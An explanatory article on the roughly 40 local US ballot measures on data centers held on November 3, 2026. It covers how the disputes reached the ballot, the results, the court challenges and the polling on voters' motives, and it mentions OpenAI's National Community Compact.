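# The November 2026 votes against data centers and OpenAI's National Community Compact

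## What are data center disputes about, and how did they reach the ballot?

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, Americans voted on about 40 local measures concerning data centers, which are buildings full of computers that store data or run software such as AI models. Voters chose to restrict data centers in nearly every case. Two days later OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a National Community Compact, a set of promises to the places that will host its future US sites. The announcement, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, also introduced a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of proposed rules for all data center developers.

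The disputes behind the votes and the compact usually begin with a single proposed site. Hall (2026) wrote on Ohio State University's farm law blog that some residents of rural Ohio welcome the technology and the business, while others fear lost farmland, heavy water use, tax exemptions and higher electricity prices. The Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse* (2026) lists construction jobs, infrastructure investment and new tax revenue among the possible gains for cities. People also disagree about who should decide, because several public bodies each control one part of a project and residents vote directly on very little of it.

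### How much power a data center uses

US data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). For a host town, the size of the site matters more than the national share. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, puts a traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts. A hyperscale data center built for AI can exceed 100 megawatts, which the agency says is as much as 100,000 households consume. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

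The agency's figures work out to roughly 1,000 households per megawatt. *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud computing business is building a 250-megawatt data center in Trenton, a small city in southwestern Ohio. Trenton had 8,197 registered voters at its last election, and at full power the site would use about as much electricity as 250,000 households.

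"Hyperscale" has no fixed minimum size. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research group in New York State, applies the word to data centers with at least 5,000 servers. Lawmakers tend to use power thresholds instead, which range from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 megawatts in Oklahoma and Minnesota in the institute's list of state bills. Many of the Ohio measures used 25 megawatts. According to IEA figures, most traditional data centers are below that threshold, while the large sites that companies now want for AI are above it.

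OpenAI's own plans are at the top of this range. Stargate is its program of large US data center sites, many of which partner companies build or own. OpenAI announced the program in January 2025, with a goal of 10 gigawatts (10,000 megawatts) by 2029. One gigawatt is roughly enough for a small American city, according to OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025). A year after the launch, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) put planned capacity at well over half the goal. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running, and others were under development in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. Partners on these sites include the software company Oracle and the developers Vantage, Related Digital and SB Energy. Ownership matters because the compact covers only future US campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future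 US computing campuses* (2026).

### Who approves a data center

A developer first needs land where zoning allows a data center, and the city or village council usually controls zoning. Wilmington, Ohio, for example, rezoned four parcels from rural residential to light industrial use for a proposed $6 billion data center.

Not every local government has this power. In Preble County, a data center must pass numerous planning approvals, while Hamilton Township has almost no zoning rules for them, according to the Ohio public radio station WYSU (2026). Butler County residents asked for a countywide moratorium, a temporary halt to approvals or construction, but the county commissioners could restrict data centers only in the areas where they control zoning (WYSU, *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium*, 2026). Hood County, Texas, dropped a proposed ban after a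 state senator threatened legal action and told the county that it lacked the authority, The Highland County Press reported.

Some developers also ask local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, a contract that forbids them to reveal details of the project. Ohio residents have repeatedly complained about these agreements, and Hall's blog describes two bills written in response. One would stop local officials from signing agreements that keep them from discussing their official duties. The other would let the public request copies of the agreements.

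In each state, a separate body, the utility commission, approves the electricity prices that regulated utilities charge their customers, known as ratepayers, and decides which groups of customers bear which costs. A large data center may need new power lines or power plants. If the utility builds them and the data center then uses less power than planned, or never opens, other ratepayers could have to cover the cost.

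Two tools are meant to prevent this. The first is a large-load tariff, which sets special prices and contract terms for customers that use very large amounts of power. Ohio's commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. It requires data centers of 25 megawatts or more to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for household utility customers. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would still pay for 85. An association of Ohio manufacturers challenged the tariff as discriminatory in the state's Supreme Court. The second tool is financial assurance, which is a deposit, guarantee or similar security that pays a project's grid costs if the project shrinks or is canceled. An Ohio bill would require it before construction starts.

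State governments control many of the tax breaks. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a calculation by the research group Good Jobs First that puts the exemption's projected cost at nearly $3.3 billion. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, paused his state's full exemption in May 2026. Lawmakers then considered a broad data center bill that would have set the exemption at 50%, though some wanted to abolish it. The legislature recessed until November without passing the bill.

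Legislatures can also stop construction statewide, but none had done so by early June 2026. The Rockefeller Institute counted 14 states that had considered a moratorium. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, for data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24 because the bill made no exception for a project under way at a former mill, though she supported a temporary halt in principle. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on June 4 and sent it to the governor.

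### How voters got a say

In many places, residents who dislike a council's decision can force a public vote. Three routes are common in these disputes. An initiative lets citizens propose a new local law. A referendum lets them challenge one that the council has already passed, such as a rezoning. A charter amendment changes the city's basic governing document, so the council cannot undo it with an ordinary vote. All three usually start with a petition that needs a set number of signatures. Councils can also put a question to voters themselves.

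Wilmington's rezoning led to referendums. Opponents filed 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 required, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a page on Ballotpedia, an online record of US elections. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, which hosts a Stargate site, residents instead used an initiative, which passed in the spring of 2026 with 66% of the vote. It requires voter approval before the city creates a special tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to finance development.

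In Ohio, a citizens' group first tried to amend the state constitution to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, which required about 413,000 valid signatures by July 1, 2026. Local campaigners then adapted the petition's wording into charter amendments for their own towns, Matter News reported. The 21 data center measures that Ohioans voted on in November were all local.

Several of them got there only after a court fight. Hall describes three cases in which local officials refused a petition and the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against them:

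- In Ashville, the village council approved the outline of a deal for two data centers and a gas power plant. It exempted the project from the village's own moratorium and declared the decision an emergency, which under the village charter put it beyond the reach of a referendum. The court accepted the charter rule but found that the council had given no adequate reason for the emergency.
- Trenton demanded 820 signatures, 10% of its registered voters, for a charter amendment banning data centers above 25 megawatts. Residents had 336. The court held that the state constitution counts only people who voted in the last election. There were 1,277 of them, so 128 signatures were enough.
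- In Sidney, where data centers had also caused conflict, residents wanted to add a way to remove elected officials to the city charter. The clerk rejected their petition because they had not filed a copy before collecting signatures. The court found that this rule covers initiatives and referendums but not charter amendments.

Petitioners elsewhere failed to get a vote. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data center. Opponents in Joplin, Missouri, collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed a disputed data center ordinance rather than send it to voters, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again. Many of the places that voted in November were therefore ones where opponents were already well organized and the law gave them a way to get a measure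 on the ballot, so these places were not a cross-section of the country.

### How opposition grew before November

Local resistance was scattered in early 2025. The tracking project Data Center Watch found at least 142 activist groups in 24 states in its first count, which the consulting firm Exponent (2025) discussed that May. By the end of the year the project had counted 396 groups, Fortune (2026) reported. Three months later the count was 833, across 49 states, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026).

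The same project, Data Center Watch, publishes the most widely cited tally of disrupted construction. *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, roughly matching the total for all of 2025. The tally combines delays with defeats, and Data Center Watch sells the project-level data separately, which makes the total harder to check. Exponent also found that the first report had included projects held up by permits or regulatory changes, and some that no local group had opposed. A few developers had withdrawn a plan and then submitted a similar one nearby. The tally is therefore better evidence that projects were running into trouble than that opponents had stopped $130 billion of construction.

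Moratoriums are a firmer measure because each one is a recorded decision by a public body. St. Charles, Missouri, was one of the first cities in the country to adopt one, a one-year ban in August 2025. In Lysander, New York, a developer had proposed a 300-megawatt data center. More than 350 people came to a board meeting there in May 2026, and the board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium. Hillsboro, a technology hub outside Portland, was the first place in Oregon to approve a moratorium, according to S&P Global.

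Local data center moratoriums spread fastest in Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers and ranks fifth among the states. Axios reported in *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance* (2026) that at least 18 Ohio communities had enacted or were considering a moratorium in early March 2026. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* that 125 were in force before the November vote. The earlier count included communities that were only considering a moratorium, so the real increase was probably larger than these two numbers imply.

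Moratoriums expire, however, so a community that wants lasting limits has to write them into its zoning or charter. In Adams County, for example, Sprigg Township adopted a 12-month moratorium in late February and Monroe Township followed within weeks, according to the campaign group Food & Water Watch (*Monroe Township, OH Unanimously Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). In November, both townships voted on permanent zoning restrictions intended to preserve farmland.

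The most striking change came in Texas, which had courted data centers for years. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, directed on June 10, 2026, that data centers pay in full for the electric infrastructure they need so that households would not have to. On August 3, he ordered the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center project waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more until the audit was finished. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called the order a striking reversal and noted that Abbott was up for reelection in November.

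Abbott's stated concern was the volume of requests. Customers had asked for 474 gigawatts of new power, about 90% of it for data centers (Foley & Lardner, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). This was more than five times the highest demand Texas had ever recorded (Pusey, *AI Boom Meets Grid Limits as Texas Pauses New Power Requests*, 2026). Given that total, many of the requests would probably never have become buildings, and Abbott asked for "verification" as well as an audit. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax incentives, water sources and cooling methods, and how far they would rely on the grid rather than generate their own power. The pause did not affect data centers already operating, according to the law firm Linklaters.

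Few Americans had voted directly on the question by then. As of August 11, Ballotpedia (2026) had identified at least eight local measures certified for 2026. Voters had already decided four, choosing tighter limits each time. Less than three months later, about 40 measures were on the ballot on a single day, and citizens rather than elected officials had initiated more than half of them, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

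## What did voters decide on November 3, 2026?

Voters favored restricting data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures that Ballotpedia tracked on November 3. The exception was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Bonatesta (2026) reported the count three days later in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected all 13 measures that asked them to allow or endorse data centers. The table groups the 41 measures by what they would do, using Bonatesta's categories.

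| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Ban large data centers, or all with some exceptions | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Halt data center development for six months | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Apply zoning rules to areas outside towns | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Require a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
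| Require financial guarantees from developers that seek tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Express opposition (advisory) | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Express support (advisory) | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Rejected |
| Rezone land for data centers | 4 | Ohio | Rejected |
| Add data centers to the permitted uses of an area | 1 | Nevada | Rejected |
| Uphold the outline of a deal with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Rejected |
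| Require extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Rejected |

Nine of the 41 votes, including all seven in Illinois, were advisory. Thirty-one of the binding votes went against data centers. Voters created new limits in 25 of those and refused permission for a particular site, area or deal in the other six.

Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of those were in Wilmington, so the Ohio measures covered 18 communities.

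### Why the published counts differ

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states. CNBC described them all as measures that would restrict construction, but 13 of the 41 on Ballotpedia's list would have helped or endorsed data centers.

The longest list is *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a results tracker by the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, cites its total of 45 measures, again with Harwood as the only exception. Redbud included a measure only if the question itself was about data centers. Besides Ballotpedia's tracking, it used a separate roundup, county election offices and local news reports, which probably explains the extra four. An Axios headline of November 5 gave the score as 43 to 1, one measure short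 of Redbud's total, so Axios may have been waiting for one more result.

Other figures are lower because they were early or counted something narrower. Redbud's tracker had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, with roughly a dozen places still to report (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Gioino reported that about 28 measures had passed in 25 localities by Wednesday morning. That figure, which is close to Ballotpedia's 27, covers only measures that voters approved, so it leaves out places such as Wilmington, where opponents of data centers won with a "no" vote.

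Ruddock wrote of votes in thirteen states rather than ten, but that number probably covers all of 2026, since Ruddock linked to Ballotpedia's list for the full year. In April, that list included a township referendum in Michigan, and Arkansas had two votes due in December. Neither state voted on data centers on November 3.

The margins below are unofficial. Redbud Consulting says none of the results in its tracker are certified, and it had to collect Maine's results town by town because the state does not report local questions. Final counts may change the percentages slightly, but the narrowest Ohio margin given here is ten points.

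### Why these places are not a sample of the country

Many of these places voted only because local opponents had organized. Towns that welcomed a data center, or never attracted a developer, mostly had no vote. The measures were also concentrated in a few states, with Ohio and Illinois holding 28 of the 41. The 40-to-1 result therefore cannot show how a typical American town would vote.

Some communities with strong opposition did not get to vote. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a data center zone needed 15,611 valid signatures and submitted 21,029, according to Ballotpedia. A state judge then blocked the referendum, ruling that an ordinance is not a law that voters can challenge by referendum under the county's charter (Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre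 data center campus because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties.

Polling suggests that opposition extends well beyond the places that voted. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of respondents said they would oppose a new data center where they live. Mahoney reports almost the same share, 77%, voting against data center development across the local measures. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since the poll concerned a hypothetical project and the measures had specific legal terms. Still, their similarity makes it less likely that the local results came only from unusually hostile towns.

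### Bans and size limits

Seventeen of the 27 approved measures were bans of some kind, and 11 of those were in Ohio. Much of the Ohio wording comes from the failed statewide petition, which would have prohibited building data centers "with an aggregate power demand exceeding 25 megawatts". The word "aggregate" seems intended to stop a developer from splitting one large site into several buildings that each stay under the limit.

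In Sunbury, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, residents voted 79% to 21% to ban data centers above 25 megawatts. Trenton adopted the same limit by 80% to 20%, although a 250-megawatt data center was already under construction there. Hubbard passed its ban by 76% to 24%. Ruddock reports that the campaign group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages and that all ten passed. A co-founder of the group named Pataskala, Urbana and Granville among the places where support was above 70%.

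Sources disagree on how many of the Ohio bans are complete. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans, in Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, and 25-megawatt limits in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury. Ballotpedia counts only three full bans, but it classifies bans with narrow exceptions as partial, which may explain the difference.

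Gioino argues that voters were limiting data centers, not rejecting them, since a modest server facility can still open under most of the new rules. That is true of the 25-megawatt limits, but the sites that AI companies now want are usually several times larger, so the limits effectively ban them. Five places also banned data centers of every size, including Edgewater, Florida, where voters wrote the ban into the city charter.

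The three Maine moratoriums are much weaker. Each lasts six months, so it will expire in about May 2027 unless the town extends it. The moratoriums give local officials time to write permanent rules.

### Zoning rules and rejected projects

Two measures in Adams County, Ohio, introduced zoning in areas outside any city or village. Neither bans data centers by name, but a developer there will now need land zoned for a use that fits a data center. In townships without zoning, developers often don't need the township's approval to build, so the township can't stop them by refusing it.

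Wilmington voters overturned the council's rezoning of four parcels for a proposed data center. The votes covered only those parcels, so the company could presumably apply again or look for other land.

Wilmington residents had also proposed an ordinance setting citywide standards for data centers' noise, lighting, emissions, generator testing, water use and heat. It allowed fines of $5,000 or $10,000 a day and gave affected residents the right to sue a data center that broke the rules, an idea its supporters took from federal clean air and water laws.

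The Ohio Supreme Court kept this proposal off the ballot on September 18, according to Court News Ohio's *Proposed Data Center Regulations for Wilmington Will Not Be on November Ballot* (2026). Ohio cities cannot create a new right to sue, and under a 2016 state law, one provision beyond a city's powers invalidates the whole petition. One justice dissented, arguing that a court should decide whether an ordinance is legal, and only after voters approve it. After the ruling, Wilmington's voters could still reject the sites but could not set conditions for a future one.

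Ashville voters rejected the outline of the village's deal with the data center company EdgeConneX. Residents had gone to court and won the right to vote on the deal, which was an agreement rather than a rezoning.

In Boulder City, Nevada, the city government asked voters whether to add data centers to the permitted uses of the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area. Voters rejected the proposal, so data centers are still not a permitted use there. The result is useful evidence because it does not depend on opponents having gathered signatures for a ban.

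### Required public votes and conditions on tax breaks

Voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided by 55% to 45% to require a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure also set enforceable standards for a development's effects on the community. It does not ban any development, and it applies to other large projects as well as data centers.

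Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure covering a single site, where General Motors operated a car plant until 2008. The city now needs voter approval before it can sell or lease the land, or approve its development, for any project costing more than $450 million. Ballotpedia reported that a developer, Viridian Partners, had proposed an 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings there, at an estimated cost of $8 billion. That project could go ahead only if it won a public vote.

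These requirements leave the decision open, but they add a risk for developers. Even with the council's support, a company may spend money on designs, land options and grid studies and then lose the vote. The requirements also give residents some leverage over terms, because the company has to offer enough to win a majority.

Voters in Perry, Ohio, instead attached conditions to public money. Their measure received 87% support, the highest of the five Ohio results with margins reported here. It requires developers of hyperscale data centers to meet noise limits, and to provide financial guarantees to the community if they want certain tax incentives. A developer that does not seek those incentives would apparently not have to provide the guarantees. Two days after the vote, OpenAI offered its own financial guarantees, but they covered different costs and OpenAI set the terms.

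### Why Harwood voted differently

Harwood has about 940 residents and lies 10 miles from Fargo. Its measure would have changed the city charter to require a stricter review before the city could approve large industrial projects, including data centers. The city would have had to obtain an independent professional review of technical information, publish more documents, hold at least one public hearing and support its decision with written findings. The measure would not have banned data centers or affected the one that the developer Applied Digital was already building there. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105, or about 76% to 24%, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

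The dispute began much like those elsewhere. In September 2025 the city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for the project. Michael Swartz, a software developer who led the campaign for the measure, told Rogelberg that residents had learned of the data center only about three weeks before construction began. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Applied Digital says it offers town halls and individual meetings well beyond what the law requires.

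The result has several plausible explanations. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the review would have applied to other businesses too and been too expensive for such a small city. Residents who disliked data centers could still accept that argument. Construction had also been under way for more than a year, so a "yes" vote could no longer stop the project that had caused the dispute. Supporters of the measure blame the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), and Swartz said local authorities had hampered their efforts.

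Without a poll of Harwood's voters, it is hard to say which of these mattered most. Grove City's measure also covered development in general, and it passed with much less support than the Ohio bans. Two towns are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that voters may be more cautious about rules that could affect other employers. Harwood's voters declined to add a review process for future projects, so headlines saying that they voted "in favor of data centers" overstate the result.

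### Do the new limits apply to projects already approved?

This question has reached court in Trenton. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district, and the real estate company Prologis says that the city then approved its plans. The building would cover nearly one million square feet and use ten times as much power as the new limit allows. Shakur (2026) reported in *Issue 17 passed in Trenton, but unknowns linger* that two days after the vote, nobody could say for certain whether the limit applied to the building.

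Prologis sued Trenton in federal court on November 12. The company argues that the charter amendment is unconstitutional and that the city cannot apply it to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project", Giella (2026) reported in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. A vested right legally protects someone who relied on the old rules. Prologis says that under Ohio law, a developer gains this right by receiving valid permits and then spending substantial sums because of them. Lawyers for Trenton taxpayers dispute that this protects the project, Nissley (2026) reported in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*.

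If Prologis wins only on vested rights, it can finish its building while Trenton keeps the limit for later projects. If the court finds the amendment itself unconstitutional, developers could use the ruling against similar bans in other Ohio towns.

The city is also an awkward defendant because its council had refused to put the amendment on the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against the council. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026) notes that the company building the data center had joined that case and, like the city, opposed the residents. On November 19, residents asked to join the new lawsuit to defend the amendment themselves. Their lawyers argued that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal", according to Nissley (2026) in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after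 developer’s challenge*.

Knobel (2026) reported in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* on November 16 that construction on the site was continuing. This may matter in court, because the more a company has built, the harder it becomes for a judge to order it to stop.

A developer that has only proposed a project has much less to rely on. After the vote in Hubbard, the mayor said a proposed 300-megawatt data center was dead. The outcome in Piqua, where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts, is less clear. Residents there approved a ban and voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. Whether the ban stops Meta may depend on which permits the company held and how much it had spent by November 3.

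Developers were already suing over restrictions that councils had adopted without a public vote. More than 25 towns in New Jersey had banned data centers by August, and two of them faced lawsuits (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*). One was Andover Township, which had planned to allow a data center but reversed its position within months. In other federal cases, developers claim that local moratoriums target them directly and violate their right to due process, meaning fair legal treatment by the government (Law360, *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). A local law can face similar claims even if voters approved it.

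### Can a state override the local votes?

In most cases, a state legislature can probably limit what local governments regulate, because they get their powers from the state. Ohio's cities and villages have more protection than most because the state constitution gives them power over local affairs. Even so, their police regulations, which include zoning, may not conflict with the state's general laws. In 2015 the Ohio Supreme Court applied this rule to strike down drilling restrictions in the city of Munroe Falls, because state law had put a state agency in charge of oil and gas wells.

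Ohio had no comparable law for data centers when the towns voted. If the legislature passed one that set statewide standards and took the decision away from local governments, developers could argue that it replaced the new charter limits. The outcome would depend on the law's wording. To pass it, lawmakers would have to overrule communities that had just approved the limits by large margins.

An amendment to the state constitution would be much harder for lawmakers to undo. The group behind the failed 2026 petition wants to try again in 2027, but it will need more than the roughly 413,000 signatures required in 2026. Ohio bases the requirement on how many people voted in the last race for governor, and turnout in November set a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

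Bonatesta listed three more local votes for December: two in Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds for data center projects, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

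## Why did voters oppose data centers, and how much did that shape the wider election?

More than 70% of Americans would oppose a data center planned near them, and rising power prices are the top reason, according to polling that Gioino cites. In spring 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten people opposed an AI data center in their own community. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports similar opposition among November voters, at 76% in both the NBC and CBS News exit polls and about three-quarters in the AP Voter Poll. NBC and CBS have shared an exit poll in past elections, so their matching figures may come from the same interviews.

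Opinion of data centers had changed quickly. By August, Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described a swing from cautious optimism to largely negative views, and worries in both parties about electricity rates, water and jobs.

### What worried people

Some of the most detailed figures on voters' motives come from an OpenAI-funded TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters nationwide, dated October 29. The leading worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%, followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters said they would expect to pay more for power if a data center opened nearby.

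Many households were already struggling with their electric bills. According to Consumer Reports figures that Lundry cites, roughly 80% of people who had lived in the same home for three years said their bill had gone up. One in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay it. This helps explain why people were worried about power prices, but it doesn't show that data centers caused the increases.

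Environmental and quality-of-life concerns were more prominent in Gallup's results. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of respondents cited them. The article was written for More Perfect Union, an advocacy outlet that favors regulating data centers. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the other polls, because Gallup's broad category could include water, noise and lost farmland, while TrueDot counted water separately. Lundry doesn't list noise among the worries in TrueDot's survey, but residents of Perry, Ohio, were concerned enough about it to vote for noise limits.

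People also objected to how officials had made decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers. This fits the complaints about nondisclosure agreements in Ohio and North Dakota, although people who feel ignored may have other grievances in mind.

Tax breaks also caused resentment, especially where public services were short of money. Matthew Rodriguez, who co-founded a community group in El Paso, told Ruddock that data centers "felt like kicking rural Texas while they were down." He said rural Texans had noticed the state giving billions to data centers while their schools were closing.

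Distrust of AI companies is harder to separate from these complaints. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, told AI companies in a leaked memo that they had a "toxic brand", Tech Brew reported. After the vote, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged that data centers had come to stand for wider worries about the cost of living, the power of big companies and towns' lack of say in their own future (Sataua, 2026, *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*). If Lehane is right, paying for power lines would address only some of the opponents' concerns.

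### How opposition divides by party

Most voters in both parties oppose a data center in their community, but opposition is more common among Democrats. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed, as were majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas.

Members of Congress are much further apart on data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every sitting member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on the issue and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters were therefore more hostile to nearby data centers than their representatives' records suggested, which made Republican candidates vulnerable on the issue.

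Many candidates changed position during the campaign. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from projects their leaders had courted for years. Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor of Wisconsin and an ally of President Trump, ran ads attacking a Democratic opponent for suggesting the state could become an AI data hub for the world, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, promised to halt construction until the legislature acted. Meanwhile, Trump defended the industry, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026).

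Democrats still seem to have had the advantage on the issue. A Hart Research exit poll gave them a 21-point lead on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicized the poll, is an advocacy group, so the size of the lead deserves some caution. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that most voters in the CBS poll who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, though Republicans who opposed one mostly stayed with their own party.

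### How much the issue affected people's votes

Estimates range from 3% to 57%, depending on the question. The table paraphrases the pollsters' questions. Lundry reports all the results except the last, which comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How large a factor AI and data centers were in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
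| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centers were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Whether those positions influenced the vote at all and, if so, how much | 33% said they did |
| TrueDot, most important issue | Which issue mattered most to the vote | 3% chose data centers, 14th of 15 issues |
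| NBC News poll before the election | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose AI data centers |

The most informative comparison is between the two halves of TrueDot's sample. The company split the sample at random, so the 24-point gap almost certainly comes from the question wording. People tend to give something some credit when asked how much it mattered, and find it easier to say it didn't matter when first asked a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's interest in a low number would not explain the gap, since both halves came from the same survey. The 56% in NBC's exit poll may also be too high because of its wording.

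Other issues ranked higher than AI and data centers. In the NBC exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) were also well ahead.

Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it that people could see and vote against. Residents could vote down a data center that they expected to raise their power bills, which they could not do with grocery prices. Reason draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. It argues that if electricity prices are the main objection to data centers, then some of the voters who named the cost of living as their top concern were also thinking about data centers. The 3% who named data centers as their top issue are a small share, but hardly anyone would have done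 so in 2024.

Both accounts link data centers to the wider election through power bills. They differ on whether to attribute voters' choices to data centers or the cost of living, and a poll that makes people choose between the two can't settle that.

### Candidates who campaigned on data centers

Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). The winners take office in January 2027, so their proposals are still campaign promises.

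In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. She promised a moratorium that would end only when Texas had new laws to protect property rights, air, water and the power supply. Stanciuc notes that lawmakers could pass them in a session that ends in mid-2027. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so if it didn't pass them then, the moratorium could last much longer unless the governor called a special session.

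Governor Abbott paused grid approvals in August and told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. By November, Texans were choosing between two candidates who favored some kind of pause, though only Abbott had been governor during the boom.

James Talarico won the Texas Senate race by 55% to 43% with almost all votes counted, according to ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). Talarico had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. That decision belongs to the Texas legislature, so he will have no vote on it as a US senator.

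Georgia Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms has called for a statewide pause in data center construction. Voters also gave Democrats control of the state's utility commission, the Public Service Commission, for the first time since 1996. Democrats had won two of its five seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centers on utility bills was a major issue. In November they kept those seats and won a third, Ruddock reports. Control of the commission may matter as much as the governor's race, because the commission can change who pays for a data center's power supply without stopping construction.

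In Michigan, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed linked concern about data centers to the rising cost of living. One of his last campaign stops was Ypsilanti Township, where residents are fighting a data center that Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Michigan plan to build. He backed a moratorium there and told reporters that the federal government should regulate the industry, which he can work on directly as a senator.

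Maine's governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause in data center construction. The outgoing governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium in April. If the legislature passes a similar bill again, Pingree will probably be more willing to sign it.

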